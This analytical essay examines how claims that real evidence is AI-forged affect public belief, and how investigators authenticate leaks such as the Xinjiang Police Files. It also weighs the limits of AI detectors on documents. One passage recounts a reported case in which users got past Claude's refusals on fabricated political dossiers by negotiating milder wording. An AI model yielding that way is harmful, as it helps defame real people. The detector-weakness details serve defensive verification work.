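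In four of the experiments, the researchers then showed some participants an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. The politician appealed to general uncertainty about what is true in one version and blamed political opponents in the other. A control group saw no response. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the change in support compared with the control group, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

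| Politician's claim | Against text (four studies combined) | Against video (February 2021) | Against video (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | +0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind this | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first study, about 44% of those who read the text without a response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

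The text results show that denying a written report can work, which looks bad for investigators because leaked records are mostly text. But they don't show whether claiming that AI forged a document would work too. Participants read a short account of what a politician had said, whereas a leaked order might have a letterhead, a signature and a file number. Also, politicians accused in a video claimed that someone had made a deepfake, while those accused in a text said only that the story was false. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the gap between text and video.

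It's also unclear whether the denials changed what people believed. Only the last study asked directly whether the politician had "really said" the words, and 44% of the control group thought so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. Three earlier studies with vaguer questions found no significant change in belief. Some people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back without believing the denial. Voters might also be harder to win over if the accusation were torture and the politician were still in power.

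Nobody seems to have published a replication with the much more realistic video generators of 2025 and 2026, so the finding that video resists denial may be out of date.

### A leaked recording in Sudan

The experiments did not test audio, but a case from Sudan involved a leaked recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men expressing controversial views on the country's 2018 revolution. In July 2023 Ardol posted a statement blaming rivals and AI, and arguing that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Investigations found the recording authentic, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026).

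Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies to the statement. About 91% distrusted it and 2% believed it. The most common reason they gave was that AI could not have produced the recording, because the men talked over one another and used inside jokes and local slang. Others thought Ardol was untrustworthy. The argument about AI was good in 2023, but generators have improved since, so more people might believe the same denial today.

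In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted audio of Sudan's army chief apparently discussing an attack on civilians. Investigators found that the audio was AI-generated. Of 106 popular replies, 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed trust. The forgery here convinced a slightly larger share of people than the false denial did, but the samples are small, and people who reply to a politician's post don't represent the Sudanese public. Many of those who replied to the presenter also rejected the caption without doubting the audio.

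### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, The Intercept (2026) reported. Early Iranian figures for the dead ranged from about 165 to 175. State media later reported 155 dead, including 73 boys, 47 girls and 26 teachers, according to B.T.'s *Trump sår tvivl om USA's ansvar i missilangreb på iransk skole* (2026).

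On 3 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) recount in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. The paper also points out that Iran's government had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. Now its officials and the bereaved families faced the same kind of dismissal.

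Other people dismissed the evidence without claiming that AI had made it. Alt News describes an X user who claimed that another photograph of the burial site showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Google's chatbot Gemini attributed the graves to the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. DW found that a viral post had passed off genuine footage of the destroyed school as showing a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan.

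Investigators authenticated the photograph by comparing it with satellite images of the cemetery and dozens of other pictures taken from slightly different angles. A forger would have had to fake all of these consistently, including the satellite companies' images. A team of eight at Human Rights Watch also investigated the strike. According to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026), they spent a week checking videos and photographs of the aftermath, the rescue work and the funerals. They also compared 25 years of satellite images with new ones showing the school and the nearby cemetery, and concluded that munitions had directly hit at least eight structures in the compound.

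The photograph was more accurate than Araghchi's caption, in which he wrote that the graves were for more than 160 girls. The later Iranian toll included 120 children, most of them boys. An investigator could accept the photograph as authentic and still reject the caption.

People on Iran's side had made the real graves easier to dismiss by sharing fake pictures. Full Fact investigated a different, widely shared picture of a burial at Minab, and a digital forensics expert judged it AI-generated. An official Iranian account also posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack that the news agency AFP found was very likely AI-generated.

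Another series of denials concerned who had fired the missile. On 7 March, President Donald Trump said that, based on what he had seen, the strike "was done by Iran" (FactCheck.org, *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran*, 2026). By 11 March, researchers and journalists had found evidence that a Tomahawk missile hit the area around the school. The United States was the only country in the war that had Tomahawks, according to *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2026). In June, Trump questioned whether the military's investigation would ever determine who was responsible (CNN, *Trump again downplays probe into potential US strike on Iranian elementary school*, 2026).

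Trump brought up AI only later, in remarks reported in July. A reporter mentioned pictures of apparent Tomahawk fragments and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. According to a transcript published by Democracy Now!, Trump agreed that it could, then added that the images might be AI-generated. By then he had been disputing American responsibility for four months without relying on that argument.

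### Forensic tools used against genuine evidence

During the same war, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead or wounded and that an AI double had replaced him. The rumours began with a real video in which a trick of the light seemed to give him a sixth finger. Netanyahu then posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands. Conspiracy theorists cited a detector that had rated this genuine video "96.9 percent AI-generated", according to an AFP report in the Oman Observer, *What's real anymore?* (2026). Other detectors rated it as real. A third video, with the American ambassador, did not end the speculation either.

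A precise-looking figure like 96.9% means little unless people know how often the detector mistakes real videos for fakes. Without understanding the tool, Netanyahu's opponents could choose the one result that agreed with them.

Some accounts went further and produced their own forensic evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines photographs that Erfan Kouchari took for a state-affiliated outlet after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A user on X posted heatmaps of them, along with output from Gemini and ChatGPT, and called the pictures "very likely all AI-generated". Two specialists thought the heatmaps looked wrong, and one noticed that the legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

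Kouchari posted his original and edited pictures side by side, though he wrote that this would not persuade his critics, and he later deleted the post. Better evidence came from Hamid Vakili, who had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. Both men supplied the same picture agency, so they were less independent than two strangers, but faking two matching views would still have taken much more work than inventing a heatmap.

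In another case, an account calling itself a research institute claimed that a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran was fabricated. It had run error level analysis, a test for uneven compression, on an Instagram screenshot that included parts of the app's interface. Its thread on X drew over 600,000 views. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented ordinary compression.

The same trick would work well against leaked records. Sources and journalists often crop a document, remove its metadata and save it again, and each step can leave marks that look suspicious to someone who doesn't know its history. An investigator who keeps the file as it arrived can at least show which marks came later.

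### Has AI made denial more successful?

Governments were dismissing evidence as fake before generative models could make convincing forgeries. Schiff and colleagues quote Bashar al-Assad's reply to an Amnesty International report on Syria: "You can forge anything these days". They also quote Spain's foreign minister, who responded in 2017 to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by talking about "fake photos" from 2012. China's government called the China Cables a fabrication in 2019. To show that AI matters, researchers would have to find that such denials work better now than they used to.

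One of the five experiments comes close to testing this. In October 2021, 2,996 people read about a scandal followed by one of three responses: an apology, a simple denial, or a claim that appealed to uncertainty about what is true. The appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the apology, but by only 0.06 compared with the simple denial, a difference that could easily be chance. Schiff and colleagues note that liars in the past may have gained almost as much from simple denials. They add that the current climate might be helping simple denials too, which would hide the effect in this comparison.

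The video results could also reflect a trend over time. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and blaming opponents began to work as a defense against video. This fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that awareness of deepfakes helps liars. However, the later study ran just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited participants through a different company. Appeals to uncertainty, which should benefit most from that awareness, still had no effect against video.

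The evidence that AI makes the public more likely to accept a denial is weak, but AI has clearly given people another reason to reject evidence they already disliked. Alimardani and Rigot report that in June 2025 some Iranians assumed their government was inventing deaths from the strikes until they saw the damage themselves. Decades of official lies had taught them to distrust such reports, and AI added to that distrust.

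Other governments, however, have their own satellites, intelligence and diplomats. An American official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Public doubts about pictures could hardly have changed what it knew. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) later traced the strike to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated. For a government that knows the truth, a claim that the pictures are AI-generated is mainly useful as an excuse for not acting.

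Good evidence can still persuade a government that is willing to act. In 2023 Human Rights Watch used videos and satellite images to report that Saudi border guards had killed hundreds of Ethiopian migrants. Germany then suspended its training programme for the guards, according to The Independent. Doubt can also have serious effects. In Gabon, a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped to provoke a failed military coup, according to Schiff and colleagues. These single cases can't show how often governments are persuaded either way.

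A bare denial should be less persuasive in court, where judges can order experts to examine a file, but it can still be expensive to answer. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, points out that saying "this could be fake" costs almost nothing, while answering may require original files, platform records, laboratory work and expert witnesses. The objection can therefore delay a trial even if the judges eventually reject it. But judges can't ignore such objections, because a defence team with little money may be unable to expose a real forgery.

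Lawyers have faced similar arguments for years. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) compares the AI objection to the "Trojan horse defence", in which a defendant blames someone else for what investigators found on a computer. No chamber of the International Criminal Court has yet ruled on a deepfake objection, so Dashti uses hypothetical cases. Nobody can therefore say whether the objection works better there than older claims of forgery did.

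### Proposed remedies

There is some experimental evidence that fact-checks work. In the second of the five experiments, an appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and a fact-check shown immediately afterwards removed almost all of that gain. But the gain was small, and real corrections often arrive days later and reach fewer people. Those who saw the false analysis of the Tehran crowd, for instance, may never have seen the newspaper's reply.

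For Sudan, Mohamed recommends AI literacy lessons, more fact-checking, tip lines and "pre-bunking", which means warning people about a false claim before they meet it. Mohamed did not test any of these. Chesney and Citron's argument suggests that some of them could backfire, because a general warning that any recording might be fake makes it easier for liars to dismiss real ones. Lessons about how to check a recording, such as looking for someone else who filmed the same event, seem less risky.

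anlen and Alimardani suggest that photo agencies should require at least basic content credentials. These would have given neutral editors a quick way to check Kouchari's pictures, although people who distrusted his employer might have rejected the credentials as well. Wider signing could also make unsigned leaks easier to deny, as *Data Governance* predicts.

Laws against deepfakes would do little about denial. Chesney and Citron consider letting victims sue the people who make harmful fakes, or the platforms that spread them, but an official who calls a real video fake has not made a deepfake. American constitutional law also protects many false statements, partly because punishing them could deter people from saying true things.

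Investigators can publish details that others can check. The research group Airwars documented the names and ages of those killed at Minab, and the Associated Press used that work in its own reconstruction, as Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes. Five months after the strike, the US government had still not accepted responsibility or released its findings. The records may do more to help a future court than they did to change the government's position.

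Dashti proposes that the side offering a digital item in court should first show where it came from. An opponent who wants a closer examination would have to give a specific reason, such as a missing original or a shadow that falls the wrong way, and the judge would decide how much further checking that reason justified. The accused would not have to prove that the item was fake, so the burden of proof would stay on the prosecution. The rule would stop lawyers from demanding a laboratory test merely because AI exists, but its effect on trials is unknown because no court has tried it.

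## Whether a model could forge a whole cache

Investigators have often treated the size of a leaked cache as evidence that it is genuine, because a government can dismiss a single order as a forgery more easily than tens of thousands of files that agree with one another. That made sense when a forger had to write every page. Generative models can now do most of the writing, which weakens the argument but may not defeat it.

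### The Xinjiang Police Files

Zenz cited the size of the Xinjiang Police Files as evidence that they were authentic when he and 14 news organisations published them in May 2022. By his account, an anonymous hacker broke into police computers in the Xinjiang counties of Konasheher and Tekes, decrypted some of the files and gave them to him without conditions. The cache contains tens of thousands of files, the latest from the end of 2018. They include officials' speeches, camp security rules, police training slides and 454 spreadsheets with details of about 301,000 people.

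The best-known items are 5,074 portraits that police took between January and July 2018. The spreadsheets indicate that 2,884 of the people in them were in some form of detention. By Zenz's count, more than 12% of Konasheher's adults from ethnic minorities were in a camp, a detention centre or a prison. *Xinjiang Police Files*, a summary by Zenz's employer, the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, also lists pictures of police drills and weapons, and gives a total of over 7,000 images.

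### How Zenz tested the files

Two speeches matter most because they connect the camps to senior officials. Zhao Kezhi, then head of China's Ministry of Public Security, gave the first on 15 June 2018. Chen Quanguo, then Party secretary of Xinjiang, gave the second on 18 June and told officials to open fire on anyone who moved against a detention site. Official reports confirm that the event where Zhao spoke took place in Urumqi, the regional capital, and a state chronicle confirms the timing and title of Chen's speech.

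Chen also describes what Zhao had said, and the description fits the text of Zhao's speech in the cache. The match is stronger because two separate offices apparently held the texts. Zenz lists Chen's transcript as coming from the Tekes police and Zhao's from the Konasheher police, although one hacker delivered both.

Zenz then looked for the fixed phrases that Chinese officials copy from their superiors. Chen's "4+2 work requirement", which includes the "absolute security" of camps and prisons, appears in the speeches and in the local camp rules. It also appears in the Xinjiang Papers, a leak of 11 classified speeches and directives from higher up the Party. David Tobin, a scholar who reviewed Zenz's analysis of those papers for an unofficial tribunal in London, writes in RUSI's *Peering into China's Decision-Making* that he trusted them because their titles, structure and vocabulary follow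 official patterns, and because public sources quote them without giving the full texts. A forger could have used those quotations too, so this evidence does more to rule out a careless forger than a diligent one.

The police cache also contained an unredacted scan of one of the Xinjiang Papers, which could be excellent evidence for both leaks. The tribunal released transcripts, but Tobin says the originals have to stay secret to protect the source. If the scan has stamps, numbers or layout that match the unpublished original, a forger working from the transcript could not have supplied them. Matching words would prove much less, because the transcripts came out in late 2021, before the police files.

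Each portrait's file name includes the person's Chinese identity number, which encodes their date of birth and sex. Zenz's team sorted the portraits by age and sex and found only a few obvious mismatches. Zenz also viewed them in the order of their timestamps. Portraits taken around the same time show the same doors and the same marks on the wall. In a series of 40, the same woman stands watch, wearing the same clothes and a camp name tag.

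He then searched for the identity numbers elsewhere and found 209 of them, about 4% of the number of portraits. Of these, 195 were in the "Xinjiang QQ Files", about 25,000 local government files that Zenz had collected in 2019 from officials' social media networks. Nine were on government websites, three were in a surveillance company's exposed database, and two were in a public database of Xinjiang detainees.

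Zenz argues that a forger would have used many more numbers that were already public. This is in some tension with his treatment of the Karakax List, where he counted a large number of matches as evidence that the List was genuine. A match rate is informative only if someone knows what rate a genuine set should produce. Here that rate should be low, because the company's data came mostly from a different prefecture and the detention lists in the QQ Files mostly from a different county. The 195 matches are the most valuable because few people could have looked them up. A sceptic will point out that Zenz was one of those people. Nothing suggests that he did look them up, but readers have to take his word that he didn't.

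The portraits have no camera metadata, but photographs from the Tekes detention centre do. Their metadata shows one Canon camera, with one serial number, in use there from September 2017 to September 2018. In one series, four minutes pass between police entering a room and an officer questioning a prisoner strapped into a chair. The dates and serial numbers are consistent, but a forger can achieve that too, because metadata is only text stored in a file.

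Finally, Zenz compared the files with buildings. A staff list assigns police to four floors in each of four blocks at one camp. Satellite pictures show four large blocks with four floors each, and a 2017 tender describes a re-education school on the same site.

### What the journalists added

The news organisations did their own checks, some of which depended much less on Zenz. The BBC rang the numbers listed for more than 150 police officers and officials, and several people confirmed their names, roles and offices, according to VOA's *Leaked Xinjiang Files Are Not Just 'Lies and Rumors'*. According to Epp, Giesen and colleagues (2022), in *Datenleak gibt einzigartigen Einblick in Chinas brutalen Unterdrückungsapparat*, the magazine Der Spiegel and its partners compared photographs with satellite images, read the GPS coordinates in some of the photographs, gave samples to forensic specialists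 and visited detainees' relatives in Turkey and the Netherlands.

One relative, Abdurahman Hasan, had fled Xinjiang in 2017. He recognised his wife in a police portrait the reporters showed him. They also told him that, according to the files, she had been sentenced to 16 years. The dates suggest that she is Tunsagul Nurmemet, whom Zenz had found in the public database of detainees. Her entry there gave the month of her detention and an address close to the one in the police files, but listed her only as being in a camp. Hasan's recognition is good evidence for the portrait, but it can't confirm the sentence, which he hadn't known about until the reporters told him.

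ICIJ also describes a comparison with a confidential European Union report that Der Spiegel obtained. The cache contains a confidential order from July 2018 telling police in Yili prefecture to watch a group of visiting European diplomats. The EU report covers a visit to Xinjiang that summer by diplomats who had complained of heavy surveillance. A forger would have had trouble getting the report, but the trip it describes was to Korla, Kashgar and Hotan, none of which is in Yili, so it shows little more than that the order is plausible.

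Epp and colleagues concluded that the files are real. USA Today, another partner, said more cautiously, in a passage that VOA quotes, that the group had found evidence supporting Zenz's conclusions but could not verify all the data and photographs. USA Today's account better describes what spot checks can do.

### China's reply and the critics

Reporters asked Wang Wenbin, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, whether the files came from Chinese police servers. He did not answer the question and called the files a smear by "anti-China forces". DW reported that the ministry also described them as "cobbled-together material". The Chinese embassy in Washington sent the journalists a statement about stability and prosperity in Xinjiang. Neither the ministry nor the embassy named any person or speech in the files that was made up, although China's government could check both more easily than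 anyone else.

Outside critics raised more specific objections, which the lawyer Patrick Macfarlane collected in the Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the ‘Xinjiang Police Files’* (2022). They object that nobody can question the hacker, and that Zenz received the files, wrote the article that authenticated them and works for the foundation that published them. Macfarlane also cites an earlier paper in which Zenz said that Xinjiang accounted for 80% of China's net new placements of contraceptive intrauterine devices (IUDs), when the figure should have been 8.7%.

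The most damaging objection concerned metadata. Twitter users noticed that the metadata of some published documents listed Zenz and a Uyghur activist as editors. The foundation replied that people helping with review, translation and names had accidentally saved the files without changing their contents, and it replaced them with the originals. That is plausible, but the foundation could have avoided the dispute by recording a hash of every file on arrival and having an independent party timestamp the list. Anyone could then have checked that the replacements are what the hacker sent.

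Other critics thought some of the faces looked computer-generated. Zenz writes in his paper that recovering and decrypting the portraits left several with wrong colours, misaligned sections or missing parts, though that may not explain every oddity the critics marked. As Macfarlane says, programs could generate convincing faces by 2018, but they made isolated heads and could not easily have put the same guard, door and stained wall behind dozens of different people.

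The journal told Macfarlane that two academic reviewers had access to the metadata and gave positive reviews. Peer review is a reasonable check on Zenz's reasoning, but it doesn't replace having someone else repeat the tests. The BBC's phone calls better answer the complaint about his role, because when an officer in Konasheher gives his own name and job, that evidence doesn't depend on Zenz's judgement. Macfarlane ends by accepting that some or all of the files may be authentic.

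### Whether size still counts

Zenz anticipated the most serious objection, that someone might leak false evidence to discredit research on Xinjiang. He replied that the cache was too large, and contained too many pictures of sensitive places, for anyone except the Chinese state to have produced it. "It's always possible to fake documents", he told DW, but faking so many images of this kind is much harder.

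The reply holds for an outside forger, but it does not rule out the Chinese state, which has the means to make such a cache and the strongest motive to discredit the research. But to set such a trap, the state would have had to expose real prisoners, officers and buildings to make the false items believable, and then reveal that those items were false to get any benefit. Its spokesmen did not reveal any such forgery in May 2022.

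The argument from size still holds for these files. They became public six months before ChatGPT's release, when image generators could not have produced thousands of pictures with consistent rooms, guards and dates. Those limits don't rule out forgery in a cache released now.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that people working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies used the company's Claude models to produce campaign plans, doctrine manuals, databases of targets and planning documents with a government organisation's branding. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Because people working for the state had wanted these documents, a leaked copy would be an authentic record, though written largely by AI. But the case shows that a model can produce many different kinds of official document for a single programme,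 which is much of what an invented cache would need.

In another case, which Anthropic labels GTG-84005, the users did invent their evidence. They ran an election manipulation service aimed at Malaysia and linked to a technology company in Istanbul. They loaded census data and millions of voter records into a system covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. They also used Claude to revise fabricated intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests and once identified a dossier as material for political defamation. The users then negotiated milder wording and continued.

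GTG-84005 combined real population data with invented secrets, and a forger of state files would want both. But it is weak evidence about how convincing such forgeries would be. Anthropic says the allegations were made up, but it does not report that any specialist mistook the dossiers for genuine intelligence files, and it found no sign that the campaign had spread among real communities. The refusals are only a modest obstacle, because a forger can use an openly available model with weaker safeguards or none.

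Consistency within a cache has lost most of its value as evidence of authenticity, because software can now keep names, dates and job titles the same across thousands of files, which used to be exhausting. Discrepancies also prove little, since real offices produce them but a forger can have a model add them. For example, two documents in the Xinjiang files give different totals for the same camp, 4,290 detainees in August 2018 and 4,528 in September. Zenz suspects that the lower total left out some special categories.

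### Facts a forger could not look up

The number of facts in a cache that were not public when it arrived is a better test than the number of files. A model with web access can look up public facts, but it cannot reproduce the face of a missing person whose picture was never online, except by luck. The table sorts the main checks on the Xinjiang files by whether the facts they relied on were already public.

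| Check | What an outside forger would have needed |
|---|---|
| Dates and titles of the speeches | Official reports, which were public |
| Fixed phrases | Mostly the China Cables and Xinjiang Papers, which were public |
| Layout of the camps | Tenders and satellite pictures, which were public |
| Camera serial number and dates | Nothing from outside, only consistency |
| Identity numbers found in the QQ Files | Those files or another official source |
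| Officers who answered the phone | A real staff list |
| Relatives who recognised portraits | Real photographs of those people |

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of genuine caches and 30% of forged ones pass a check. A genuine cache is then three times as likely to pass as a forged one, so each pass triples the odds that the cache is genuine. Ten passes multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. A sceptic who began with odds of 100 to 1 that the cache was fake would end with odds of about 590 to 1 that it was genuine.

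Suppose the forger had read the same public sources as the investigator and used them to satisfy eight of the ten checks. This forgery would pass those eight as often as a genuine cache would, so they don't change the odds. The other two multiply the odds that the cache is genuine by 9. Even after the cache passed all ten checks, the sceptic would still put the odds that it was fake at about 11 to 1.

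Failed checks are evidence too. With the same figures, a genuine cache fails a useful check 10% of the time and a forged one 70% of the time, so one failure divides the odds that the cache is genuine by seven. That would cancel most of the gain from the two useful successes. Investigators who publish only the matches they found therefore leave out some of the most informative results.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, so that a forger who passes one is no more likely to pass the next. This is rarely true of real checks. If three forgers in ten have stolen a genuine police register, those three will get the identity numbers, addresses, job titles and phone numbers right, and the other seven will get them all wrong. Each check exposes 70% of forgeries, but a forged cache that passes one will pass the rest. Ten checks that all depend on the register therefore multiply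 the odds that the cache is genuine by about 3, the same as a single check.

The same problem affects the Xinjiang files. The identity numbers, the staff list and the portraits could all have come from one break-in at a real police office. Together they are very strong evidence that somebody had genuine police data, but much weaker evidence that every other file came from the same computers.

The fourteen news organisations did not provide fourteen independent checks, because they all worked from the files Zenz gave them and shared their results. Two strangers who each recognise a different relative in the photographs provide stronger evidence than two newsrooms examining the same spreadsheet. Even so, one stolen set of official photographs could explain both recognitions.

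### One false file among thousands

A cache's size can even help a forger who starts with genuine files. In a tainted leak, the real files pass every test, so people assume the few inserted or altered files are genuine too. Hulcoop and colleagues could compare the leaked files with David Satter's originals in their 2017 Citizen Lab study, but a police force whose files have leaked is unlikely to provide its own copies.

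Someone who wants to taint a leak first has to find the right document to change, and AI has made that easier. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, including mailboxes from drone manufacturers and government bodies. The case involved theft, not tampering, but a group that can sort that much material can also find the one email where a changed sentence would do the most harm.

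Spot checks are poor protection against a few forgeries in a large cache. Suppose a cache has 10,000 files and investigators examine 300 of them at random. If 100 files are fake, the sample will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one is fake, the chance of picking it is 3%, and the investigators would still have to notice that it was fake. Random samples can therefore show that a cache is mostly genuine, but they provide almost no evidence about a particular document.

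Investigators should look most closely at the files on which the most depends. In the Xinjiang cache, those are the speeches, which are also among the easiest items to forge. Zenz describes the transcripts as plain Word documents with a simple header and no official formatting. He says they are unusually blunt because they are raw transcripts. That is sensible, but a forger who wanted to incriminate Chen would also have made him blunt. The portraits, phone calls and identity numbers have no bearing on whether Chen said those words.

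Other files give the speeches some support. Under camp rules in the cache, guards must fire a warning shot at escaping detainees and then shoot them dead, as one would expect if local police were following Chen's instructions. A forger would have had to alter those rules too, or read them before writing the speech. There is no evidence that anyone did either, and the speeches are probably genuine. Still, the evidence for them is weaker than for the portraits, and a prosecutor who wanted to use Chen's words would need a second copy from an unconnected source. Such a copy may exist, since officials across the region would have studied the speech.

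### When the archives open

The best second copy is the one in the government's own files, which investigators can usually reach only after the government has fallen. CIJA's investigators smuggled documents out of Syria while Bashar al-Assad was in power. Since his fall in December 2024, an investigator with a copy of one of them, such as a 2014 order, can look for its number in the issuing branch's register, if the register has survived.

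A match would be strong evidence, because someone forging the order in 2014 could not have seen the register. A missing entry would be harder to interpret, because officials may have destroyed the page or never registered the order.

The Damascus Dossier, which ICIJ and its partners published in 2025, allows a looser comparison. Its photographs came from the military police, where the photographer codenamed Caesar had worked. They support his account of an office that photographed and numbered the dead, but they can't confirm his individual pictures because they show people who died later.

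The dossier is also a leak. Caesar's pictures had been famous for a decade by then, so a forger could have copied their format. Files that investigators find in the building and photograph in place would be a better test of the earlier leaks, although even there someone may have removed or planted papers in the confusion after the government fell. The most useful matches would involve unpublished details of the earlier documents, such as a register number on an order that CIJA had kept private.

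## Whether detectors can recognise a generated document

Checking a cache against outside records can take months, and many leaked pages contain nothing to check. Detectors that examine the page itself for signs of machine generation would be much quicker, but they are less reliable on documents than on photographs, and they also flag genuine pages.

### What an image detector looks for

Many image generators build a picture in a compressed form and then expand it to full size. This tends to leave faint regularities in the fine texture that people can't see. Developers train a detector on many real and generated pictures until it can tell them apart, largely by these traces. The detector gives each new picture a score, often between 0 and 1, and labels it fake if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real pictures.

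Detectors are trained mostly on photographs of people, animals and places, where skin, grass and brick provide texture across the whole frame. A memo is mostly blank paper, where a generator leaves few traces for a detector to find. The sharp edges of small letters, which genuine documents also have, can hide those traces. Leaked documents have often also been printed, scanned and sent through a messaging app, and each step replaces some of the fine texture with marks of its own.

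*Beyond Natural Images*, a September 2026 study, measured how much harder documents are for detectors than ordinary photographs. The researchers collected 545 photographs of real documents, such as books, receipts and tickets, and 545 ordinary photographs. They had the same generators redraw both sets, some pictures lightly and others almost completely. They tested six detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it classified 95% of the real images as real.

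The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%. The six detectors' average fell from 77% on ordinary photographs to 70% on documents. Two of them account for about two thirds of that fall, and the other four lost less than 4 points on average.

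DDA, the detector with the best AUC on both sets, caught 72.7% of the generated photographs but only 59.4% of the generated documents. It did much worse when a generator had changed a document only slightly. With one generator, it caught 58% of the heavily redrawn documents and 23% of the lightly redrawn ones.

Many detectors look only at the centre of an image, which may be blank in a document. When researchers scored 25 overlapping parts of each image, the scores varied more within documents than within photographs. With some detectors, whether a page passed could depend on which part was scored.

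These were all photographs of paper, but many leaked records are "born-digital", meaning they have only ever existed as files. The researchers used Google's Nano Banana 2 model to change words in born-digital pages and tested 12 detectors on equal numbers of real and edited pages. None was right more than about 51% of the time, which is little better than guessing. This is the study's most important result for someone worried about one altered date in a leaked PDF.

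### A harder test in 28 languages

The other large test covers screenshots as well as paper. For *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 real images full of text and had models generate 10,000 fakes on similar subjects, in 28 languages. They tested 14 specialised detectors and three general AI models. The best, a detector called GAPL, was 79.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

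Most errors were missed fakes. DDA passed 94% of the real images but caught only 11.6% of the fakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 38% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 51%. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

The detectors performed worse on degraded images. After strong JPEG compression, a detector called DFFreq labelled every image real. Random noise made it label almost every image fake. Simulated moiré, the rippled pattern that appears when someone photographs a screen, made it label about four in five real images fake, and GAPL's score fell to 50% in the same test. A leaker who can't safely copy a file may well photograph the screen, so genuine leaks are especially likely to be mislabelled in this way.

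### Why the two studies disagree about dense text

Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors became less accurate as images contained more text, and called this the "Text Density Curse". *Beyond Natural Images* reports the opposite. The detector DDA caught 45% of the fakes when given only blank parts of the page and 63% when given parts full of text.

Most of the disagreement comes from the threshold. *TextFake* kept it fixed, while the other study reset it for each level of text density so that 95% of real samples passed. For one detector, B-Free, that threshold was 0.78 for blank areas but 0.21 for dense text. A generated page full of text that scored 0.3 would therefore be suspicious, because 95% of real pages like it score below 0.21. But with the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector would classify the page as real.

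*Beyond Natural Images* also reports that several detectors got worse on dense text at a fixed threshold of 0.5, so its explanation is convincing for its own data. That explanation doesn't fully account for the *TextFake* results, because DDA could barely rank fakes above real images there, and no threshold can fix that.

To set a sensible detection threshold, an investigator needs genuine pages of the same kind for comparison, ideally from the same office and scanned and compressed in the same way. Free online detectors don't usually let users set a threshold this way.

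### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a cache has 1,000 pages and 10 of them are generated. At the rates reported in *Beyond Natural Images*, the detector DDA would catch about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag 5% of the 990 genuine pages, or about 50. Only about one in nine of its roughly 56 alarms would be correct.

The table shows how much this depends on the share of fakes and on the test that the error rates come from.

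| Generated pages in 1,000 | Source of DDA's error rates | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | *Beyond Natural Images* | 6 | 50 | About 1 in 9 |
| 10 | *TextFake* | 1 | 59 | About 1 in 50 |
| 500 | *Beyond Natural Images* | 297 | 25 | About 9 in 10 |

Investigators rarely know which row of the table applies to their case. A leak from an anonymous account that has posted forgeries before may belong in the last row, while a cache that has passed many outside checks belongs nearer the first.

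The detector could still save time in the first case. By examining the 56 flagged pages closely, investigators would see 6 of the 10 fakes, whereas 56 pages chosen at random would probably include one at most. But they would be wrong to call a page a forgery just because the detector flagged it, or to trust the other 944 pages, which would include 4 fakes.

Running several detectors helps less than it seems to, because developers often train them on similar images and they tend to make the same mistakes. If four detectors flag a document as generated, that may be only slightly stronger evidence than if one does.

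### How good the forgeries are

Weak detectors matter less if experts can still spot the fakes. In a January 2026 study of generated identity documents, Vinogradov found many flaws. The models produced misshapen letters and unreadable small print, smoothed away security patterns, and imitated printed texture with grain that was too regular. Vinogradov concluded that people may be overestimating the threat from models used without modification.

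That was one specialist's judgement of selected examples, with no measured error rate. Vinogradov also warns that the telltale details are harder to see in blurred, compressed or badly lit pictures.

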